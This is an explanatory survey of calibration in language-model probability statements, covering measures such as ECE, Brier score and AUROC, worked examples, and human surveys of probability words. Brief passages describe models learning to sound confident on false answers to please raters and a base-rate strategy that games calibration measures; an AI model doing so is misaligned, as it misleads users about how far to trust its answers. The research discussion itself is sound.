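# Calibration of language model probability statements against human judgement and against observed frequencies

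## Probability statements and the two standards they are judged by

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask chatbots many questions that have no certain answer, and the replies contain probability statements, which express how likely something is in numbers ("80%") or in words ("likely", "almost certain"). Researchers judge these statements by two standards. The first is whether things given a particular label happen as often as the label implies, and the second is whether readers interpret the label as the probability it was meant to express.

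A language model's probability statement can be judged by how often the event occurs and by whether the reader understands the probability the model's words stand for. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot about a new medicine and read that a serious side effect is "unlikely". By the first standard, the statement is right if, across all the cases in which the model calls a side effect unlikely, the effect occurs in few of them. By the second, it is right if the patient comes away with roughly the probability the model attaches to the word. A statement can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the model, when asked to put a number on "unlikely", gives 2%, and the effect occurs in 2 in 100 such patients. If this patient takes the word to mean 20% and therefore doesn't take the medicine, the model's probability matches the observed frequency but the patient has misunderstood it.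 If the patient also thinks of 2% but the effect occurs in 20% of such patients, the patient has understood the model's probability, but that probability is too low.

Something similar can happen when a model only passes a message along. In *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (2026), a University of Southern California news article, Ballon imagines a doctor who notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are unlikely, meaning a 1 or 2 percent chance. An AI assistant turns the note into an email that mentions "a meaningful risk", and the patient considers skipping the shot. Research on the subject makes the same distinction, with *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) treating how models interpret probability words and how reliable their expressed confidence is as related but separate questions.

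### Numbers and words

Numerical probability statements include percentages, fractions and ranges. Verbal ones include adverbs ("probably"), modal verbs ("might") and whole phrases ("almost no chance"), as well as hedges such as "I think" when they express how likely something is. Numbers are often less exact than they look. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people round to multiples of five, so "a 65% chance of rain" is usually an approximation. Words are vaguer still, and one word can cover a wide range of probabilities.

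A probability statement can be about an event in the world, as in "This side effect is unlikely," or about the model's own answer, as in "I am fairly sure the capital is Canberra." Both kinds can be checked, but researchers often prefer the second because an answer key shows immediately whether each answer was right.

### Four quantities and how to get them

A model's internal confidence is calculated from the probabilities it assigns, at each step of generating an answer, to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the model gives its answer, rescales them to add up to one, and uses the largest as the model's confidence in its choice. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, give a toy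 example in which the model assigns 0.46 to answer C. For short open questions, they ask the model to mark its own answer true or false, and use the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence.

Assigning a probability to a longer free-text answer is harder. One can average the probabilities of its tokens, but Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) objected in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that this measures uncertainty about the wording. If ten different sentences would make the same claim equally well, each may get a low probability even though only the phrasing is in doubt. Lin and colleagues note that a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work has confidence in the vaccine, not in a string of words.

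Repeated sampling avoids much of this and needs no access to token probabilities. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, put each question to a model ten times and took the share of the most frequent answer as its confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten gives 0.7. The intuition, explained in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is that a confident model should give stable answers. With free text, someone first has to decide which answers mean the same thing. A stable answer can also be false, since a model that has learned a common myth may well repeat it every time.

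A researcher's choice of method depends partly on whether token probabilities are available. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the interfaces to recent closed models return them less consistently than older ones did. Reasoning models pose a different problem because they write out their working before they answer. The working has usually settled the answer by the time it is complete, so the token probability at the end is close to 1. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) documents this pattern in an open-weight OpenAI model's solutions to maths problems. To capture the uncertainty before that point, a researcher has to sample the whole response several times, including the working.

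Stated confidence is easier to collect, because it is whatever the model writes. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, ask the model first for its answer alone and then for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer is correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees its earlier answer again and picks one of ten phrases, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Nothing in either procedure forces the stated confidence to match the internal confidence, because the model generates it the same way it generates any other text.

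Perceived confidence is a judgement made by the reader. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question and the model's explanation of its answer, kept the model's probabilities hidden, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In their toy example, the reader gives a probability of 0.95 to a wrong answer to which the model gave 0.46. Terranova and colleagues instead asked for a lower and an upper bound on how likely the model *seems to consider* its answer to be correct. Responses to the two questions can differ, because a reader who distrusts chatbots may notice that the reply sounds certain and still give it even odds of being correct.

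The second standard is observed frequency. Researchers group statements that carry the same probability label and calculate the share that turned out to be true. They can check exam answers quickly against an answer key, but for forecasts of elections or drug trials they have to wait for the outcome.

### What should agree with what

Each of the properties below sets one thing against another.

| Property | What it compares | Example |
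|---|---|---|
| Outcome calibration | Probability statements and observed frequencies | Of the answers that a model marks "80%", 80 in 100 are right |
| Reader agreement | What a model means by a probability word and what people take it to mean | A model uses "likely" for about 70%, and people who read "likely" think of about 70% |
| Faithfulness | Stated confidence and internal confidence | A model gives the same answer in six samples out of ten and writes that it is 60% sure |
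| Discrimination | Confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones | Right answers mostly come with "90%", wrong ones with "40%" |

Overconfidence is a failure of outcome calibration in which a model's stated confidence is higher than the observed frequency supports, as when it marks its answers "90%" and only 60 in 100 are right. A low probability can also be overconfident. A model that calls side effects "unlikely" when half the patients have them is too confident that patients will avoid them.

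*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) stresses that faithfulness requires a model's wording to match its internal state, whereas factual accuracy requires a match with the outside world. A model that returns the same false date in every sample and calls itself certain is faithful but wrong. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is also distinct from calibration. In the paper's example, a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust.

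Reader agreement depends on "what a model means", a phrase that needs a working definition because there is no speaker's intention to consult. Researchers can ask the model what number a probability word stands for, or they can look at the internal confidence that tends to accompany the word when the model uses it. There is no reason to assume the two will match, just as a person's definition of "soon" may not match when that person arrives.

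Outcome calibration is also harder to measure when the statement is a word. "80%" can be compared directly with the observed frequency, but before checking whether "unlikely" is calibrated, someone must decide what frequency it stands for. The ten-phrase prompt settles this by printing a range beside each phrase ("Unlikely" is 0.3 to 0.4). *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two other methods. One is a table of 115 expressions compiled from studies in which people rated what each one means. The other is a table fitted to a model's own record, which gives each expression the value that best accounts for how often the model was right when it used it. A model can do badly against the human table because it is often wrong or because it uses the words differently from people, so the score mixes the two standards. The fitted table ignores how readers understand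 the words. It could assign "possible" a value of 0.9, which would be useful to a program that processes the answers but misleading to a patient who reads them.

### Why one forecast cannot be calibrated

If the patient takes the medicine and the "unlikely" side effect appears, that does not show that the statement was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. A single case can refute a probability only if it was 0% or 100%. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) gives the example of a person who assigns a probability of .7 to a claim that turns out to be false. That alone does not invalidate the assessment, but if the same person assigns .7 to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 of them are true, something is wrong with the assessments.

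Calibration is a property of a set of probability statements. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes how to test it for weather forecasts by taking all the days on which the forecaster put the chance of rain near 30% and checking whether it rained on about 30% of them. One advantage of this test is that it does not require knowing the "true" probability of rain on any particular day, which may not exist and could not be measured if it did. The same applies to the probability that a patient has a side effect, since each patient either has it or does not.

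The set of statements has to be large enough, because a short run of results proves little. A model whose "80%" labels are perfectly sound will still get six or fewer right out of ten about one time in eight. How the tester chooses the set also matters. A model's "unlikely" may match the observed frequency across all medicines because the model overstates the risk for antibiotics and understates it for blood thinners, and the label then misleads someone taking blood thinners. Dawid allows the tester to check almost any group of days, provided the choice does not depend on whether it rained.

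Reader agreement and faithfulness can be measured for a single statement. A researcher can show one sentence to a hundred patients and ask each for a number, or sample a model's answer to one question ten times and compare the consistency of the answers with the confidence the model stated. Yona and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which holds or fails for each answer, from calibration, which describes many answers together.

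### What human text can teach a model

Most of a language model's training material is text written by people, and the first stage of training rewards the model for predicting it. This is a good way to learn how people use probability words. A model can learn that people call rain "likely" when the clouds are dark and a win "likely" for the leading candidate, that "very likely" is stronger, and even what percentage people name when asked what "likely" means.

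The training text doesn't record how often the model itself is right. The people who wrote "likely" had their own knowledge and blind spots, and most of them wrote before the model had answered any questions. Lin and colleagues illustrated the mismatch with GPT-3, a model from 2020 that beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than they are at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. A person can be certain of that answer, but GPT-3 would have been miscalibrated if it had copied that certainty.

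People also hedge for reasons that have little to do with how likely something is. Ulmer and colleagues list politeness, deference to someone of higher status and the wish to avoid blame. A writer who has no doubt can still write "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", and the text doesn't show why they chose "might".

Hedges that a model imitates probably carry some information about its accuracy, because writers tend to hedge about obscure or disputed matters, and the model will often get those wrong too. But Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn a rule such as "always hedge when the question mentions something rare" without drawing on its internal state. Such a model could look well calibrated on a test full of obscure facts, even though it would also hedge on the obscure facts it had right. Xia and colleagues, who trace stated confidence back to individual training documents,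 similarly warn that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

Later training could grade a model's answers and tie its probability statements to the grades. In one common later stage, people instead compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A rater who cannot check a medical claim has to judge the answer mostly by how it reads. If raters like a firm tone, the model will learn to use it for false answers as well as true ones.

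## Theory: the measures, and why meeting one standard does not ensure the other

A calibration test may produce thousands of probability statements and outcomes, which researchers summarise with a few measures, usually the expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that all three need only a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right.

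A small example shows how the measures differ. Two models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right. Model A marks every answer "60%", like the perfectly calibrated but unhelpful model in Yona and colleagues' example. Model B marks 50 answers "80%" and gets 45 of them right, and marks the other 50 "40%" and gets 15 right. Model B's labels help the user decide which answers to check, but neither label matches its observed frequency, which is 90% for the first group and 30% for the second.

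### Expected calibration error

To calculate ECE, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds, in each bin, the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k \rvert$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_k$ is the share of correct answers in the bin and $\text{conf}_k$ is its average confidence. For Model B the formula gives 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 0.5 × |0.30 − 0.40| = 0.10. For Model A it gives zero, which is a perfect score, even though Model A is less useful.

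Any model can do as Model A does and give every answer the base rate, which is the overall share of answers that are right. This strategy can even produce a lower calibration error than honest forecasting. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact chance of each of many events, and these chances are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If every distinct forecast has its own bin, each bin holds one event, which either happened or didn't, so the gap between forecast and outcome is at least 1/3 in every bin. A forecaster who always says 50% has a single bin, and if about half the events happen, its gap shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example with this result and adds that forecasting the base rate gives a lower error than honest forecasting on all the calibration measures known before it.

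Wider bins avoid the problem of one event per bin, but errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a probability of 82% and gets 49 right, then gives 50 answers a probability of 98% and gets 41 right. A bin from 80% to 100% has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90, so ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each stated probability, ECE is 0.16.

Small samples usually push ECE the other way, making it too high. If ten answers each carry a well-calibrated probability of 80%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between that probability and the observed frequency. With a thousand answers, the average gap is about 0.01. ECE counts every gap as positive, so chance gaps in different bins do not cancel. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) separates these two sources of error and proves that limited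 data inflates binned ECE on average. The combined error can be in either direction, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), and adding bins does not always reduce it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably recover a squared version of ECE from a finite sample without further assumptions.

Language models make binning harder because they use so few percentages. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 and found that each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. On these figures, that label accounts for about 0.14 of the model's ECE of 0.15. The rest of the scale contains so few answers that the measured gaps between confidence and accuracy there are unreliable.

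### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected score is

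$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on the model's stated probability, and the first is smallest when $p = q$. The best strategy is therefore to state the true probability, which also makes the score attractive as a training reward.

Summing over labels gives a more informative version. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers with label $k$, $p_k$ the probability it states, $q_k$ its observed frequency and $\bar q$ the base rate. Then

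$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar q)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar q(1-\bar q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

This split comes from a 1973 paper by Murphy, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation. The calibration term, which many papers call "reliability", is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution is how far the labels' observed frequencies spread around the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the model's labels cannot change it.

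Model A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is the uncertainty term, 0.24. Model B has a calibration term of 0.01 and a resolution of 0.09, so its score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16. Lower Brier scores are better, so Model B, the more useful model, ranks higher. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) makes a similar comparison between a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain and one whose percentages are slightly wrong but separate wetter days from drier ones. Whatever decision they face, people who act on the second forecaster's percentages never do worse on average than people who act on the first's, and they often do better.

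Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare because the uncertainty term changes with the base rate. A model that gets 95% of answers right on a test can score 0.0475 by writing "95%" every time. The three parts of the score are also hard to estimate from small samples. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) reports that the usual estimates are biased, and that after binning they may not add up to the score.

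Two forecasters with equal scores may not be equally useful. In an example from *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, one system gives a probability of 0% for a sixth of the cases, 50% for two thirds and 100% for the remaining sixth. Another gives about 21% for half the cases and 79% for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a resolution of 1/12. Suppose a doctor treats any patient whose probability of disease is above a threshold, and treatment is worth more the further the probability is above it. The first system is then worth more at a threshold of 25% (0.292 against 0.269), but the second is worth more at 50% (0.144 against 0.083).

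### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Model B has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher label in 1,575 of them and the same label in 750, so AUROC is 0.81. For Model A every pair is a tie, and AUROC is 0.5.

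| | Model A (always "60%") | Model B ("80%" or "40%") |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If Model B wrote "99%" in place of "80%" and "90%" in place of "40%", it would be badly overconfident but still score 0.81. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that a signal can be well calibrated without discriminating, and vice versa.

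AUROC depends only on how the labels are ranked, so a researcher can calculate it for "likely" and "almost certain" knowing only which is stronger. For the same reason, a high AUROC is not evidence that readers infer the right probability from either phrase.

### Three numbers behind every word

ECE and the Brier score need a number for each word, and there are two obvious candidates, the model's reading and the human one. For any probability word, let $f$ be its observed frequency when the model uses it, $m$ the number the model means by it, and $r$ the average number that people take from it. The three are linked by simple arithmetic:

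$$f - r = (f - m) + (m - r)$$

The gap $f - m$ is the calibration error of the model's number. The gap $m - r$ is the difference between that number and the average reader's interpretation of the word. Their sum, $f - r$, is how far the word misleads the average reader about the observed frequency. If any two gaps are zero, so is the third, but one zero gap does not guarantee either of the others. For the patient who read "unlikely" as 20% when the model's number and the observed frequency were both 2%, $f - m$ was zero but the other two gaps were not.

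The gaps can also cancel. If a model assigns 80% to "likely" but is right 70% of the time when it uses the word, and people take the word to mean 70%, then readers get the correct probability even though the model is miscalibrated relative to its own 80% figure and disagrees with them about the word.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and uses two words, 50 times each:

| Word | $f$ | $m$ | $r$ | $f-m$ | $m-r$ | $f-r$ |
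|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| "almost certain" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Average size of gap | | | | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.175 |

ECE, with each word as its own bin, is 0.125 if the researcher uses the model's meanings and 0.175 with human ones. The model and people give "almost certain" the same meaning, but that meaning is 15 points from the observed frequency. A researcher who compared only the model's meanings with human ones would miss this error. They would find an average difference of 0.05 and might conclude that the words convey probabilities accurately.

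The average difference in readings doesn't determine how much higher ECE will be with human meanings than with the model's. If people read "likely" as 90% instead of 70%, they are still 10 points from the model's reading, and the average difference is still 0.05. But their reading now matches the observed frequency, so ECE with human meanings falls from 0.175 to 0.075. In general, ECE with human meanings can differ from ECE with the model's meanings by at most the average difference in readings, in either direction.

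Binning can distort this comparison too. With five equal-width bins and 80% placed in the top one, the model's readings of 80% and 95% share a bin. The model's overconfidence about one word then offsets its underconfidence about the other, and the ECE computed from its readings drops from 0.125 to 0.025. The human readings of 70% and 95% stay in separate bins, so the ECE computed from them remains 0.175. Binning therefore accounts for most of the apparent difference between model and human meanings, since it widens the gap in ECE from 0.05 to 0.15.

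This model's "likely" answers are also right more often than its "almost certain" ones, so its AUROC is 0.40, which is worse than chance. Replacing $m$ with $r$ does not change the AUROC, because "almost certain" has the higher value under both.

### Readers who disagree

So far $r$ has been an average, but each patient or client acts on their own reading. Suppose reader $i$ takes a word to mean $r_i$. The reader's expected Brier score is $(r_i - f)^2 + f(1-f)$, for the same reason as before. Averaged over all readers, this becomes

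$$(r - f)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(r_i) + f(1-f)$$

The variance of the readings is added in full, even if the average reading is exactly right.

For example, suppose that answers marked "likely" are right 70% of the time. If everyone reads the word as 70%, the expected score is 0.21. If half the readers take it to mean 50% and half 90%, the average reading is still 70%, but the variance of 0.04 raises the expected score to 0.25. A person who ignored the wording and always said 50% would also score 0.25. A committee that averaged its members' readings would avoid this increase, but someone reading a chatbot's reply alone has no other readings to average.

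Real readers do differ this much. Terranova and colleagues collected bounds from native speakers of seven languages and excluded people who failed the attention checks. Some of the remaining speakers still gave ranges for the same answer that did not overlap, so no choice of $m$ could have matched all of those readers.

### Readers who know the record

A reader who has seen how often a model's "likely" answers turn out to be right can ignore the word's usual meaning. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes a person who reports a probability of .80 that medical images contain a certain type of cell, when only 60% of those images do. A decision-maker who knows this record can treat the person's .80 as .60.

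In the two-word example, a reader who knew the model's record would read "likely" as 90% and "almost certain" as 80%, and would have an expected Brier score of 0.125. A reader who used the average human readings would score 0.156, which is worse than the 0.1275 of a reader who ignored the words and assumed that 85% of all the answers were right. Any two distinct labels would be equally helpful to the informed reader, because the calibration term is zero for that reader and only resolution matters.

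The informed reader may be a computer program with a log of past answers, or a doctor who has worked with the same radiologist for years. Most chatbot users have no such record. Estimating a frequency near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 outcomes for a single word, and users often never learn whether an answer was right. A new version of the model may also use the word differently. These users must rely mostly on the word's meaning in ordinary English, so the relevant gap for them is $f - r$.

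Probabilities that better match observed frequencies do not necessarily do more to improve people's own calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells were to be of an immature type that can indicate cancer. They practised on 100 images with predictions from an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, then judged images without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts. Only the group shown the original probabilities became better calibrated, with the calibration term of their Brier scores falling from 0.063 to 0.041. The novices had started out far too certain, and this group seems to have learned to be more cautious in general rather than to recognise which cells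 were hard to classify. The experiment did not use a language model, and it tested what people learned from probabilities rather than how they read them.

### Words as distributions

Representing a phrase by a single number discards both the disagreement among readers and the vagueness in one person's usage. A person may, for example, use "highly likely" for anything between 80% and 100%. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) instead represents each phrase as a probability distribution over the scale from 0 to 1. It uses beta distributions, a flexible family of curves with two parameters. "Maybe" could be a wide hump centred on 50%, and "exactly equal probability" a narrow spike at the same place.

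Their version of ECE splits each statement across the bins. If "maybe" has the distribution Beta(2, 2) and there are five equal bins, a statement with that word counts as 30% of a case in the middle bin, 25% of a case in each of the bins beside it, and 10% of a case in each of the outermost ones. Let $\pi_{ik}$ be the share of statement $i$ that falls in bin $k$. The weight of the bin and its observed frequency are then

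$$\hat w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \pi_{ik}, \qquad \hat q_k = \frac{\sum_i \pi_{ik}\,y_i}{\sum_i \pi_{ik}}$$

The average confidence $\hat c_k$ in each bin uses the same shares, and the final step is as before:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \hat w_k\,\lvert \hat q_k - \hat c_k \rvert$$

If every word stands for a single probability, this is the ordinary formula. When words stand for a range of probabilities, each statement contributes to many bins, so the plotted curve of observed frequency against confidence changes much less with the number of bins than it does under that formula.

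The new version of ECE penalises vagueness as well as error. Suppose a speaker uses only "maybe", with the distribution above, and is right exactly half the time. The average meaning of the word equals its observed frequency, so ordinary ECE is zero. In the new version, the observed frequency is 50% in every bin, including those near 0 and 1, and the score is about 0.19. This penalty for vagueness resembles the variance term in the Brier score, and it puts the two kinds of ECE on different scales.

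Wang and colleagues applied the method to radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, each pair from scans of the same patient taken within 12 hours of each other. Because a CT scan shows more detail, they treated the CT report as the truth and checked the probability words in the X-ray report against it. They took the meanings of the words from a survey of 142 radiologists, who disagreed widely. About 5% of them said "possibly" meant a probability of 0–5%, 18% said 10–25% and 17% said 25–75%.

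Radiologists were generally underconfident with weak words such as "possibly", meaning that the condition was present more often than the word implied. They were overconfident with strong words such as "likely". They also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis, a common partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection, which is more ambiguous on an X-ray. Individual radiologists favoured different words, with one preferring "may" and another "likely". A single table of corrections for "likely" would therefore suit some doctors and conditions better than others.

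The CT reports are an imperfect reference because they contain hedges too. Wang and colleagues convert each hedge into the probability that its distribution places above 50%. A language model also extracted the diagnoses and words from the reports. Its accuracy on a hand-checked sample was between 88% and 97%, depending on the type of scan and how the accuracy was averaged.

The method can also suggest which words to swap, for example "may" for some uses of "present" and "likely" when the diagnosis is fluid in the lungs. Wang and colleagues caution against taking this too far. As with Model A, turning every "present" into "maybe" could lower the calibration error, but the treating doctor would learn much less from the reports.

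Tests of 2024 language models illustrate the difference between $m$ and $r$. On science exam questions, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.20 when it chose from a list of words whose meanings came from a survey of 123 people, mostly students, and 0.11 when GPT-4o itself supplied both the words and their meanings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ECE fell from 0.19 with the survey list to 0.09 with GPT-4o's list. The two lists contained different words, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of vocabulary rather than from a difference in readings. Still, the lower figures describe calibration for someone who gives the words the same meanings as GPT-4o, which an ordinary reader does not.

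Later work extends the idea from single words to whole answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a beta distribution of perceived confidence for each answer, with the mean as the central reading and the concentration showing how strongly readers agree. It argues that calibration is necessary but not sufficient, because two models can have similar average calibration and give very different impressions of individual answers. The paper's own measure, "Faithfulness Divergence", is largest when readers agree that an answer sounds certain and the answer is wrong. Despite its name, the measure compares perceived confidence with the outcome, not with the model's internal confidence. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) prompts models to express how unsure they are about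 their own probabilities, rather than measuring readers' perceptions.

### When the right answer is a spread of opinions

All these measures assume that each answer is either right or wrong. Some tasks have no single right answer, because competent people disagree. One is natural language inference, in which a person reads a statement and decides whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The ChaosNLI dataset has 100 human votes for each pair of statements. For "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing", 35 people chose "correct", 31 chose "neither" and 34 chose "incorrect".

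Researchers usually treat the majority label as the truth. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that a hypothetical oracle that predicts the human votes exactly can then have a poor ECE. For the woman at the loom, the oracle gives "correct" a probability of 35%. Because "correct" is the most common label, the oracle's answer counts as right, and the same happens for every other item. The oracle therefore has an accuracy of 100% but a much lower average confidence, so by ECE it is severely underconfident. On one part of ChaosNLI, its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that Baan and colleagues had trained for the task, was much worse at predicting the votes but had a better ECE of 0.14.

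Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the votes directly, one item at a time. Their strictest measure adds up the differences across the possible labels and halves the total:

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \lvert p_c(x) - h_c(x)\rvert$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the model's probability for label $c$ and $h_c(x)$ is the share of people who chose it. If a model gave the loom item probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, its error would be 0.45. The oracle's error is always zero. Unlike ordinary calibration, this measure applies to a single statement, because the thing to match is a whole distribution of votes and not one outcome. It also needs no bins.

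Whether a correction seems to work depends on the measure. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, which looks like near-perfect calibration, but the average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched people almost exactly on fewer items.

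The question "What would most people say?" does have a definite answer. If the oracle's 35% is meant as the probability that "correct" is the majority label, the oracle is underconfident, because it has the votes and should assign 100%. ECE against the majority label is a reasonable test of that probability. It is the wrong test if the 35% is meant as the chance that a randomly chosen person would pick "correct", which is how Baan and colleagues think a model should express human uncertainty. A researcher has to decide what the probability refers to before choosing the measure.

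Measuring against the votes takes many votes per item, and careless answers can look like real disagreement. Baan and colleagues also warn that a single set of votes may mix groups with different views, and that the spread of opinion in one population may not hold in another. The same problems arise when finding out what people mean by "likely", where the only evidence for the right reading is a spread of human answers.

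## Surveys: what people take probability words to mean

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

Efforts to attach numbers to probability words began with a misunderstanding inside the US government. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates circulated a report that described an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was on the board that approved the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the same wording, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

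Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart. Their first attempt started from 11 phrases and gave each its own odds. They dropped it because the evidence behind most estimates was too inexact to support such fine distinctions, and because readers would not notice them anyway. The second attempt started from the numbers and had five levels between impossibility and certainty:

- "almost certain", 93%, give or take about 6 points
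- "probable", 75%, give or take about 12
- "chances about even", 50%, give or take about 10
- "probably not", 30%, give or take about 10
- "almost certainly not", 7%, give or take about 5

Some colleagues objected that this gave ordinary language a false precision. Kent called them "poets" and himself a "mathematician", but he conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate.

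In one study, 23 NATO officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", in which only the probability phrase changed, and assigned a probability to each. Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019), in *Perception of Probability Words*, quotes the study's conclusion that the officers were not using Sherman Kent's scale, even though they knew it.

### Asking people for numbers

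To find out what people mean by probability phrases, rather than what Kent's chart prescribed, researchers usually give them a list of phrases and ask for a percentage for each. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, did this with 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at about the time Kent was writing. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people answered within 10 points of the most common response. "Probably" and "likely" met this standard, with 90% of the analysts within 10 points of 75% for "probably" and 83% within 10 points of 70% for "likely". "Serious possibility" did not, with only 49% of the analysts within 10 points of the most common answer. The policy officers tended to give lower numbers than the analysts, which is the direction of the misunderstanding in 1951.

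Lichtenstein and Newman published a similar study in 1967, and psychologists have repeated the exercise many times since. Teigen (2022) reviews this work in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* and consistently finds that groups agree well on average but individuals differ by more than most people realise.

In 1986, Wallsten and colleagues proposed capturing the vagueness of one person's usage by asking how well a word describes each of many probabilities between 0 and 100%. The answers form a "membership function", which is 0 where the word does not fit at all and 1 where it fits perfectly. One person's function for "likely" might be 0 at 40%, rise to 1 at 70% and fall to 0.5 at 85%. Unlike the probability distributions that Wang and colleagues use, a membership function records how acceptable the word is at each probability, and its values need not add up to one.

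The drawback is that each person has to answer a great many questions. To shorten the task, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked for a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum, and joined the three into a triangle. The choice of method seems to matter little for average meanings. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked for single numbers, acceptable ranges, and the words that suited a given number, and the three methods agreed closely.

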